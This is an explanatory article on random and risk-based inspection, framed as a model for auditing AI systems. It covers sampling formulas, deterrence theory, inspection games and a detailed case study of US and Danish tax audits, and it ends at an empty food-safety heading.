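# Random and risk-based inspection as a model for auditing large numbers of AI systems

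## How inspection by sample detects and deters violations

Inspection by sample means enforcing a rule by examining only some of the things it covers. Tax offices audit a small share of returns, food inspectors open a few boxes from a shipment, and medicines regulators visit only some factories in a given year, because inspecting everything would cost too much. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same constraint, since developers can copy and modify more models than any outside body could examine one by one.

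A *unit* is whatever the inspector selects and examines, such as a tax return, a factory or an AI model. The *register* is the list of all units from which the inspector can draw, and *coverage* is the share of those units that the inspector examines in a given period. *Prevalence* is the share of all units that are in violation. The *hit rate* is the share of inspected units in which the inspector finds a violation, and it equals prevalence only if the inspector selects at random and misses nothing. Most inspectors do miss some violations, and *sensitivity* is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. Under *random selection*, the inspector draws units by chance, with known probabilities. Under *risk-based selection*, the inspector picks the units in which a violation seems most likely or most harmful.

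### Three aims that need different samples

An authority may inspect a sample to estimate how common violations are, to find at least one violation if there are any, or to make each would-be violator fear detection. A sample that works well for one of these aims can be poorly suited to another.

Estimating prevalence requires inspecting many randomly selected units. Suppose 1% of units are in violation and an inspector with a perfect test examines 300 at random. The inspector should expect to find about three violators, but a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval for prevalence of 0.2% to 2.9%. Narrowing that to half a percentage point either way takes roughly 1,500 inspections. If the test catches only half of the violations, the measured rate will be around 0.5% however many units the inspector examines, and the inspector can't correct it without knowing the test's sensitivity.

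Finding at least one violation is a more modest aim, and it suits goods that are accepted or refused as a lot. A plant health officer who finds one infested fruit, for example, can refuse the whole lot. Random selection is not essential for this purpose. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) is the treaty under which countries coordinate their checks on traded plants. Its international sampling standard, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), allows targeted sampling when the sole purpose is to raise the chance of finding a pest. However, the result cannot support statistical inferences about the rest of the consignment.

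Fear of detection depends on each violator's own chance of being caught, because one taxpayer's dishonest return is no ground for penalising another. That chance depends on the number of inspections relative to the number of units.

### The chance of finding at least one violation

Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *n* the number of units that an inspector draws at random. A single inspection yields a finding only if the unit is in violation and the inspector notices, which happens with probability *ps*. It comes up empty with probability 1 − *ps*. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them come up empty with probability (1 − *ps*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one finding is therefore

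1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

The sample size needed for a desired confidence *C* is *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *ps*). With 1% prevalence, a perfect test and 95% confidence, this is 299 inspections. With a sensitivity of one half, it is 598. Prevalence and sensitivity enter the formula only as a product, so a test that is half as sensitive requires twice as many inspections. *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments*, a biosecurity paper, gives the same figure of 598 for a regulator with a perfect test who wants a 95% chance of catching contamination at a prevalence of 0.5%. In practice, regulators nearly always round it to 600.

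It is easy to underestimate how often inspectors miss things. The IPPC standard warns against assuming a perfect test, because some pests are hard to see, some infected plants show no symptoms and inspectors make mistakes. It allows the calculation to use a lower detection rate, such as 80%. At 1% prevalence, that rate raises the number of inspections required from 299 to 373.

The formula does not include the size of the population because the chance of finding a violator on each draw depends only on the share of violators. A draw from 100,000 units with 1,000 violators has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting one as a draw from 1,000 units with ten. Small registers need slightly smaller samples, since every clean unit that the inspector sets aside raises the share of violators among those left. To be 95% confident of finding at least one violator at 1% prevalence, an inspector needs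 to sample 258 units from a register of 1,000, 294 from a register of 10,000 and 298 from a register of 100,000.

Inspecting 2% of everything is therefore a poor rule for detecting violations. According to the sampling tables of the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), inspecting 20 units from a lot of 1,000 gives 95% confidence of detecting an infestation only if at least 14% of the units are infested. In a lot of 100,000, the same 2% is 2,000 units, enough to detect a prevalence of 0.15%.

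Inference from a sample assumes that the items form one coherent population. Under the IPPC standard, the items in a lot should be alike in origin, grower, packing facility and so on. The standard says that combining several commodities for convenience may make inference from the sample impossible. Clustering also matters, because if pests spread within cartons, inspecting all hundred fruits in two cartons gives much less information than inspecting one fruit from each of a hundred cartons.

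Inspectors often find no violations in a sample, but they can still estimate how high the prevalence, *p*, could be. If the test is perfect, the chance that *n* random inspections all come back clean is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* inspections without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. For example, 300 clean inspections give an upper limit of about 1%.

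The rule is best known from medicine. *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in any trial participant. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples larger than 30 and raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were, which applies equally to any inspectorate. If a test has sensitivity *s*, the ceiling becomes 3/(*ns*), so the same 300 clean results from a test that catches half of all violations support a ceiling of 2%, not 1%. An inspectorate that doesn't know the sensitivity can't calculate a ceiling. Even a perfect test leaves some chance that violations remain among the units not sampled.

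### Why deterrence depends on coverage

If 100 out of 10,000 firms are breaking a rule, an inspectorate that examines 294 of the 10,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one offender. On average it will find three, and the other 97 will carry on. The relevant number for any one offender is its *detection probability*, which is its chance of being inspected multiplied by the sensitivity of the inspection.

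The standard account of how that number affects behaviour comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. If *d* is the detection probability, *Y* the income from the offence and *F* the penalty in money terms, the expected utility is *d*·U(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *d*)·U(*Y*). For someone indifferent to risk, a violation pays if the gain *g* exceeds *dF*.

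With 5% coverage and 50% sensitivity, *d* is 2.5%, so a violation worth 1 million is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds 40 million. Population size hardly mattered for finding a single violation, but it matters a great deal here. The table shows the penalty that would exactly offset a gain of 1 million, using the sample sizes above and assuming a perfect test.

| Units on the register | Violators at 1% prevalence | Inspections for a 95% chance of at least one finding | Each violator's chance of an inspection | Penalty that cancels a gain of 1 million |
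|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 25.8% | 3.9 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% | 34 million |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% | 336 million |

There are good reasons to doubt that large penalties can make up for rare inspections. Becker reasoned that, because inspections cost money and fines only transfer it, the cheapest policy for offenders who are neutral or averse to risk is to push the probability of detection towards zero and raise the penalty to match. He connected this with the harsh sentences and low odds of capture of criminal justice in Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a larger fine can't be collected. People with experience of the courts have also long held that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, which in Becker's framework would mean that offenders like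 risk. The survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour* reports that most studies find a deterrent effect from the probability of punishment and a weaker one from its severity.

Deterrence is more complicated for companies because the person who decides to break a rule is often not the one penalised. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) showed theoretically that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at the firm and at the managers themselves. They also argued that discounts for firms that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can add to the harm by making misconduct more profitable.

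An average detection probability can also mislead. A sensitivity of one half may mean that an inspection has an even chance of catching any violator, or that it reliably catches one kind of violation and always misses another. The chance of finding at least one violation in a sample is the same in both cases, but the deterrent effect differs. In the second case, a violator who knows that the test misses its kind of violation has no reason to fear inspection at any level of coverage.

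Deterrence takes two forms, distinguished by what violators know or think they know. *General deterrence* is the change in behaviour among those who have not been inspected but might be next, while *specific deterrence* is the change among those who have been inspected. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, point out that the basic economic model leaves no room for specific deterrence, because taxpayers who already know the audit rate and the penalty learn nothing new from an audit. If they are unsure, an audit can push them in either direction. They may conclude that audits are more common than they thought, or they may conclude that they are unlikely to be audited again and report less. Researchers call the second response the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers' supposed belief that no second shell lands in the same hole, and laboratory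 experiments have produced it. An inspection that misses a violation can also weaken deterrence, since the violator learns how little the inspector can see.

### The inspection game

Becker treated the probability of detection as a value the authority sets, which leaves out how inspectors respond to what they find and how violators respond to inspectors. Game theorists began to study these responses during the arms-control debates of the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the research institute RAND, Dresher modelled an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use on a series of events, such as seismic tremors that might be nuclear tests. He also noted that the inspected party might tamper with the population from which the sample is drawn. *Inspection Games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), surveys the field that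 grew out of this work.

In the simplest version, one inspector decides whether to inspect and, at the same time, one inspectee decides whether to commit a violation. The inspectee gains *g* from a violation and loses *F* if it is caught. The inspector loses *k* by inspecting and gains *r* by catching a violation. Inspection is perfect, *F* is larger than *g*, and *r* is larger than *k*. In each cell below, the inspectee's payoff comes first.

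| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | *g* − *F*, *r* − *k* | *g*, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −*k* | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, which makes inspection wasteful. If the inspector then stops, the inspectee violates, which makes inspection worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. The inspector is indifferent when the violation rate *x* satisfies *xr* − *k* = 0, so *x* = *k*/*r*. The inspectee is indifferent when the inspection rate *y* satisfies *g* − *yF* = 0, so *y* = *g*/*F*.

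The penalty does not affect the equilibrium violation rate. Suppose a violation gains 1 million, the penalty is 10 million, an inspection costs 20,000 (*k*) and a catch is worth 400,000 to the inspector (*r*). In equilibrium, the inspector inspects 10% of the time and the inspectee violates 5% of the time. If the penalty doubles, nobody would violate at the old inspection rate, so inspectors would find nothing and cut back until, at 5% inspection, violations became attractive again. The violation rate would return to 5%, the rate at which the expected value of a catch equals the cost of an inspection. Tsebelis (1990) reached this conclusion in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* and advised those who want less crime to change the payoffs of the police. One way to do this is to make inspections more sensitive. If they catch only a share *s* of violations, the equilibrium violation rate is *k*/(*sr*),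 so a better test lowers it.

How far the result applies depends on the inspector's reward. In the game above, that reward, *r*, is the same whatever the fine. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analysed ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fine. In equilibrium, the rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare-dodging is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces both. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes a related objection about tax evasion, that the usual reading of the game is misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

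People in laboratories do not follow the equilibrium closely either. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 participants in Leipzig play a version in which inspectees could steal from one another over 30 rounds. The theory predicted that raising the penalty would leave theft at 50% and reduce inspection from 83% to 20%. When the penalty was high, participants did inspect less, though the drop was smaller than predicted, and they also stole less. Rauhut and Junker argue that punishment works precisely because people are not clever enough, or not well enough informed, to play the equilibrium.

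In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulate finite groups of citizens and inspectors who copy peers that did better, until chance fluctuations eliminate one behaviour. High penalties tended to wipe out crime, as did penalties barely above the gain from crime, while intermediate penalties worked worst. But when inspectors were very rare compared with citizens, the penalty and gain stopped mattering. The simulated population became entirely criminal if crime started below the threshold *k*/*r*, and crime died out if it started above. The imitation rule is too crude to base policy on, but the threshold makes sense, because inspectors who are rewarded only for catching violations have no reason to inspect when violations are rare enough.

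### What changes when the inspector commits first

That last problem disappears if the authority can commit to an announced inspection rate and the inspectee believes it. The inspectee then does better by complying whenever the rate exceeds *g*/*F*. With the figures used above, a published rate slightly over 10% ends violations when the penalty is 10 million, and a rate slightly over 5% does so when the penalty is 20 million. Penalties matter again, much as in Becker's account, because a higher penalty lets the authority inspect less often without losing compliance.

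Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. Avenhaus shows that it still works when inspections can produce false alarms. In his arms-control example, the inspected state sometimes violates if the inspector announces nothing. When the inspector credibly announces how strict its test will be, accepting the false alarms that come with that strictness, the state complies in equilibrium, even at the point where it has nothing to lose by violating.

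An authority's commitment to an inspection rate is hard to make credible. Once everyone complies, every inspection costs money and finds nothing, which is hard to justify to a finance ministry. An authority that measures its success by violations found will be tempted to let the rate fall, and inspectees who suspect this will behave as in the game without commitment. A legal minimum rate, or a draw that outsiders can watch, makes it harder to cut inspections. The authority should publish the rate and keep the selection secret. Munich's ticket checks were close to the theoretically correct frequency, but fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, when in equilibrium they should have covered all of it. Avenhaus suspected this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before being checked.

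Even with commitment, the inspector must also decide how thinly to spread the effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses an inspector with two inspectees and a limited budget. If each extra hour on a site adds more to the chance of detection than the hour before, the inspector should pick one site at random and spend all the hours there. If returns diminish from the start, the inspector should divide the hours between both sites. A test that reveals nothing until the inspector has done a lot of groundwork therefore favours a few deep inspections of randomly chosen sites.

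### What risk-based selection gains and loses

Hardly any authority selects purely at random, because targeting high-risk firms can find more violations with the same number of inspections. Suppose a risk score picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 firms in the earlier example, and these include 60 of the 100 violators. With a perfect test, 300 random inspections across all the firms would find three violators on average, while 300 within the high-risk group would find 18. The advantage can be greater still where violations also differ in harm.

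Targeting leaves the authority knowing less about firms as a whole. Its hit rate is now 6%, six times the true prevalence, and its files contain nothing about the 9,000 firms outside the group. If it uses those files to update the risk score, the new score will be based only on firms that the old one selected, and it will keep missing any type of violation that the old one missed, even after more years of targeted inspections.

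Concentrating inspections on the high-risk group also affects deterrence. Violators in that group face a 30% chance of inspection, compared with 3% under random selection, while the 40 violators outside it face none. If firms can work out what the score responds to, others will make themselves look like those 40, which is a version of the tampering that Dresher worried about in 1962. Concentration is only a limited concern in itself. In the arms-control models that Avenhaus cites, the best plan puts more effort into the strata where violations are most profitable, and violations cluster there as well. But those are not necessarily the strata where inspectors found violations last year, and the models do not support cutting the inspection rate elsewhere to zero.

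The authority can avoid most of the damage with a moderate loss of detections. If it directs 240 inspections at the high-risk group and draws 60 at random from the whole register, it should find about 15 violators instead of 18, and every firm has some chance of being inspected. Sixty random inspections are too few to measure prevalence, though. Even if none of them found a violation, the rule of three would only put prevalence below 5%. A usable estimate requires a random sample several times larger, or results pooled over several years.

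### Harrington's two groups

A unit's own record is a natural basis for a risk score, and the unit can change it. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington built a model on this to explain why firms often comply with regulations even though inspections are infrequent and the law limits the fines, a pattern that Becker's test cannot account for. In his model the authority divides firms into two groups and inspects one, the strict group, more often than the other. A firm caught violating in the ordinary group moves to the strict group, and a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group may move back.

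Suppose a violation gains a firm 1 million a year, the law caps the fine at 4 million, and inspections are always accurate. If the authority inspected all firms at the same rate, it would have to inspect 25% of them a year to make violations unprofitable. Instead, it inspects 5% of the ordinary group and 20% of the strict group each year. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a 50% chance of moving back to the ordinary group.

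In the ordinary group the expected fine is 0.2 million a year, so the firm violates. In the strict group it is 0.8 million, still less than the gain, so Becker's test would again predict a violation, worth 0.2 million a year to the firm. But complying in the strict group also gives the firm a 10% chance each year of returning to the ordinary group, where the expected fine is lower. For a firm that discounts the future by 5% a year, returning is worth about 4.2 million, so a 10% chance of returning a year from now is worth roughly 0.4 million today. That is more than the 0.2 million the firm gives up by complying, so it complies as long as it stays in the strict group.

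Each year 5% of the ordinary group moves into the strict group and 10% of the strict group moves out, so the strict group settles at a third of all firms. The authority inspects 10% of firms a year overall, and a third of firms comply. If it spread the same inspections evenly, every firm would face an expected fine of 0.4 million and none would comply. Economists call this gain in compliance *enforcement leverage*. The leverage is limited, because two thirds of the firms in the example are violating at any given time, and the others comply so that they can return to the ordinary group and violate again. The scheme also depends on a register in which a record follows the firm, because an owner who can close a company in the strict group and open a new one in the ordinary group escapes the scheme.

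In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory. Participants moved between two groups that differed in inspection probability and fine size. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of bounded rationality, in which people do not always find the best choice, accounted for the gap. An authority that used Harrington's scheme should therefore expect a gradual response to its inspection rates rather than a sudden switch from violation to compliance.

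## Income tax audits in the United States and Denmark

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, runs random and risk-based audits separately. Its National Research Program (NRP) audits a small random sample of individual returns to measure how much tax people fail to report. Its ordinary audits, which it calls operational audits, go to returns that look likely to produce extra tax.

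The IRS stratifies the NRP sample by sorting returns into groups based on reported income, self-employment and tax credits claimed, then drawing at random within each group. It weights the results to represent all filers. Examiners go through an NRP return almost line by line, whereas an operational audit usually covers a few issues.

The IRS also uses data from the random audits to choose which other returns to audit. It fits its main risk score, the Discriminant Function, to these data to estimate how likely an audit is to significantly change the tax owed. The IRS does not fit this score to the results of operational audits, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Stanford and other universities with IRS staff. This avoids basing the score only on the kinds of return that the IRS already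 selects.

In the IRS's *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual Data Book, the agency reports that it closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax. Americans file more than 150 million individual returns a year, so even if all of those audits had been of individuals, coverage would have been about a third of one percent. Coverage is much higher for people with very large incomes. For tax year 2021, the most recent year that is past the usual deadline for audits, the IRS gives these rates:

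| Reported income, before losses | Share of returns audited |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |

These bands are based on reported income, which taxpayers partly control. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at an estimated 1.9 million people who had reported losses or no income. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), about 37% of them belonged in a higher income category after an audit, some in a much higher one.

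### A smaller sample chosen with machine learning

The IRS drew a random sample of about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, when it pooled three years of results to keep its estimates precise. As its resources declined, it cut the sample to 3,400 returns for 2016 and 4,000 for 2017. Other things being equal, a cut from 14,200 returns to 4,000 nearly doubles the margin of error.

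For tax year 2019, the IRS selected 4,000 returns by the old method and, to try to learn more from a small sample, another 4,000 with machine-learning models. The models score each return for its risk of non-compliance and the amount of tax at stake. For 1,500 of the second 4,000, the IRS grouped returns by how much it might learn from them about types of non-compliance that recent NRP audits had seldom covered, then drew at random from every group. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax.

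GAO criticised how the IRS managed this change more than the idea behind it. The IRS abandoned the old method after 2019, years before it had the audit results needed to compare the two. It had no plan for evaluating the new method and no performance targets. No single set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models, and some drafts contradicted each other. IRS officials replied that the redesign was a pilot, but by then it was the only method the IRS used.

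By August 2025, the IRS had carried out three of GAO's six recommendations, mainly by completing the technical documentation. It had also written an evaluation plan, but GAO considered the plan incomplete. The agency had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the research division has since lost 63 employees who had worked full- or part-time on AI.

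Smaller samples are a particular problem for estimates about subgroups. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. The IRS is looking at ways to fill such gaps with results from operational audits, which are plentiful. But the IRS chose those returns because they looked suspicious, so it can't simply average their results with the random ones.

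### Combining revenue and measurement in one selection

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure non-compliance. They treated selection as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. Here each tax return is a machine, and the payout is the extra tax that an audit finds. They also required the audits to produce an unbiased estimate of average under-reporting across all taxpayers, including those not audited.

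The researchers used data from NRP audits of tax years 2006 to 2014, so they already knew the outcome for every return. In each simulated year, a selection method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns for audit. After a year's delay, the results were used to retrain a model that predicted under-reporting from 500 items of information about each return. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

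Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, sorts returns into bins by predicted under-reporting. It picks a bin at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that bin. Every return therefore has a known probability *p* of selection, and the researchers can correct for the targeting by weighting each result by 1/*p*. For example, a return with a one-in-fifty chance of selection counts for fifty returns. If *r* is the extra tax found by an audit, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average extra tax per return in a population of *N* returns is the sum of *r*/*p* over the audited returns, divided by *N*.

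| Selection method | Extra tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
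| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions raised the most money, though the differences in revenue among the four targeted methods were within the margin of uncertainty. This method also gave an estimate of under-reporting that was consistently off by about 16%. Adaptive bin sampling removed almost all of that bias and still found more than three times as much tax as random selection, but its estimates varied 1.7 times as much from one run to the next as those from a purely random sample of the same size.

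The method may perform less well in practice. The simulation treated examiners' findings as the truth, so even an estimate that was unbiased in the simulation would leave out whatever examiners miss. The simulated taxpayers also did not react to the selection rule, whereas real ones might learn what attracts an audit. Henderson and colleagues warned that auditing only the returns with the highest predictions might do worse in a larger population. In their data, this approach seemed to explore by accident because noisy predictions led it to select many ordinary returns.

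### Income that examiners miss

Random selection does not make an audit more sensitive, and the IRS believes that its examiners miss a lot of misreporting. To correct for this, it compares different examiners' results on the same line of the tax return, adjusting for other differences between the cases. It then estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found and scales up everyone's results to match. This technique, *detection controlled estimation*, generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with that line.

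For tax years 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, NRP examiners find only about half of the under-reported tax, even though their audits are the most thorough that most individuals could face.

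It is hard to know whether the method's estimates are right. The method can't reveal anything that every examiner misses, and if some examiners wrongly assess extra tax, it may scale up the other examiners' results to match those mistakes. The IRS told GAO that it could not check the results by auditing the same taxpayers again. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and ordinary NRP examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally picked out different issues, which suggests that the "best examiner" in the NRP data is not good enough for those returns. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) also found that random audits rarely uncovered offshore accounts that their owners later disclosed.

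The cuts to the sample make this worse, since fewer examiners will reach 15 returns of the same kind. GAO also found that the division whose examiners do the audits was unfamiliar with the technique, so nobody was using the estimates to identify weak training. The IRS has been working with an outside group on a new method, which it planned to use in its tax gap report due in summer 2026.

### Why third-party reporting matters more than audits

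US taxpayers pay a surprisingly large share of what they owe, given how few returns the IRS audits. The civil fraud penalty is 75% of the unpaid tax, so someone who evades $100 and is caught owes $175. By Becker's test, evasion is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 57%. Even people who report more than $10 million in income have only a 6.6% chance of being audited, and an audit may miss what they have hidden. Yet the IRS estimates that taxpayers paid about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time in 2014 to 2016.

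Most taxpayers have little opportunity to cheat, because employers report their wages to the IRS, and banks and brokers report their interest and dividends. The IRS can compare these reports with tax returns by computer. It estimates that people misreport about 1% of income subject to substantial third-party reporting, and about 55% of income subject to little or none. Wages accounted for only $7 billion of the $278 billion lost to individual under-reporting, while sole proprietors' income accounted for $80 billion. About 65% of sole proprietors under-reported that income, by an average of $13,500, counting only what examiners detected.

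The main benefit of document matching is that it prevents misreporting. A worker who knows that the IRS has a copy of the wage statement reports the right amount in the first place. For wages, matching comes close to inspecting every return with a very sensitive test, which no audit programme could afford. In fiscal 2025, the IRS closed 987,460 cases in its main matching programme and assessed $5.9 billion, or about $6,000 a case, compared with about $54,000 in recommended tax for each audit. These figures don't include the tax that workers report correctly because of matching.

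Differences in reporting explain only part of the gap between 1% and 55%. People who want to evade tax may choose self-employment, and the higher figure depends partly on an uncertain adjustment for undetected income. A Danish experiment found a similar pattern using direct audits. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The working-paper version put evasion at 0.3% of income that third parties reported and 37% of income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported 95% of income, overall evasion was only about 2%. According to NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the researchers concluded that evasion is low in rich countries more because of third-party reporting than because people are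 morally reluctant to cheat.

However, third-party data only works on the items it covers. Since 2011, US payment companies have had to report card sales to the IRS. *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) found that the sole proprietors most affected raised their reported receipts by up to 24%, but largely offset this by claiming higher expenses, which nobody else reports. The source must also be independent of the taxpayer. An employer has a reason to report wages accurately because wages reduce its taxable profit, but a customer who pays a builder in cash for a discount has no such reason.

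### How audits affect later behaviour

The Danish experiment also tested whether the threat of an audit deters evasion. In the year after the audits, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, including some it had audited and some it had deliberately not audited. It told some recipients that they would certainly be audited and others that the probability was one half. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the stated probability was higher. An audit the year before had a similar effect. Neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

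The effects of the earlier audits and of the letters are good evidence of specific and general deterrence, respectively. But the letters' threatened audit probabilities were 50% and 100%, far higher than any tax authority could apply to all taxpayers. The results don't show how taxpayers would respond if coverage rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, or whether they would notice.

The best US evidence on specific deterrence comes from the NRP, because the IRS chose taxpayers for those audits at random. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) found that each dollar spent on audits of tax years 2010 to 2014 directly raised $2.17 on average, and $6.30 for taxpayers in the top 0.1% by income. It then used the random audits to estimate how much more tax people paid in later years because of an audit, which was at least three times what the audit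 itself had raised. Including this later revenue, an additional dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners returned more than $12, and a dollar spent on people below the median returned about $5.

These returns would still be high if the estimates were off by a good deal. Random audits are more thorough than operational ones and may leave a stronger impression on the taxpayer, in which case an operational audit would bring in less later revenue than estimated. But the estimates leave out general deterrence, so if audits also make other people more honest, the benefit is larger than Boning and colleagues calculated.

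Some people may also respond to an audit in the opposite way from the average. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) examined about 7,500 self-employed Americans. It estimated that those who had to pay more tax after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the following year than they otherwise would have, while those who were assessed no additional tax reported about 15% less. The second group may have resented the audit, or the examiner may have missed income that they were hiding. The IRS had not chosen these people at random, so the evidence is weaker than that from the NRP. Still, it suggests that audits that find nothing can reduce the income people later report, as well as take up examiners' time.

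### Racial disparity in audit selection

Better targeting would reduce the number of compliant people audited, but the result depends on what the score is designed to predict. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection systems do not use race. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used names and places of residence to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, then calculated the range of audit rates consistent with those probabilities.

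Most of the disparity came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. In simulations of other ways to select these claimants, looking for the largest amounts of under-reported tax did not raise audit rates for Black taxpayers. Those rates tended to rise when the selection rule aimed to minimise audits that left the tax bill unchanged, or looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all under-reported tax. Selecting for the number of errors found favours small, easily proven mistakes over large amounts of hidden business income, although minimising no-change audits spares compliant taxpayers and the IRS can check credits cheaply by post.

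In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits, and would change how it selected the rest. This shift is consistent with the simulations by Henderson and colleagues, in which the methods that found more tax tended to select people with higher incomes. Checking whether new selection rules treat credit claimants fairly will require random audits of those claimants, but the NRP now includes far fewer of them.

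### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since then, the IRS has lost much of its capacity to audit. In August 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reported on enforcement over the previous three fiscal years. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*, staff in examination and collection fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 19,612 a year later and 17,517 in January 2026. In an earlier report, TIGTA (2026) found that about a third of revenue agents, the employees who audit the financial records of people and businesses, had left.

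New audits of individuals fell by 30% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and by 27% for those with incomes above $400,000. The division that handles small businesses and the self-employed, where third-party reporting is weakest, opened no audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives further figures from the August report. New audits of partnerships fell from 6,709 in fiscal 2023 to 1,589 in fiscal 2025, a decline that began before the staff cuts. Revenue from audits rose from $7.1 billion to $10 billion in fiscal 2024, then fell by 35% to $6.5 billion.

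Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, but it is a poor measure of audit activity because 87% of it in fiscal 2025 came from collecting tax that the IRS already knew people owed. Automated notices, which the IRS had suspended during the pandemic and restarted in 2024, helped it collect these debts. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, but that total also combines revenue from audits with the collection of known debts.

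A growing economy can raise tax receipts even while evasion increases, so the record $5.3 trillion paid in fiscal 2025, about 7% more than two years earlier after inflation, does not show that compliance held up. Random audits measure compliance directly, but they take years. The IRS published its estimate of the tax gap for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, and it projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022 largely by assuming that people comply as they did in earlier years. If taxpayers have noticed that audits are rarer and are reporting less as a result, that projection will miss the change.

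## Food safety inspection and product sampling

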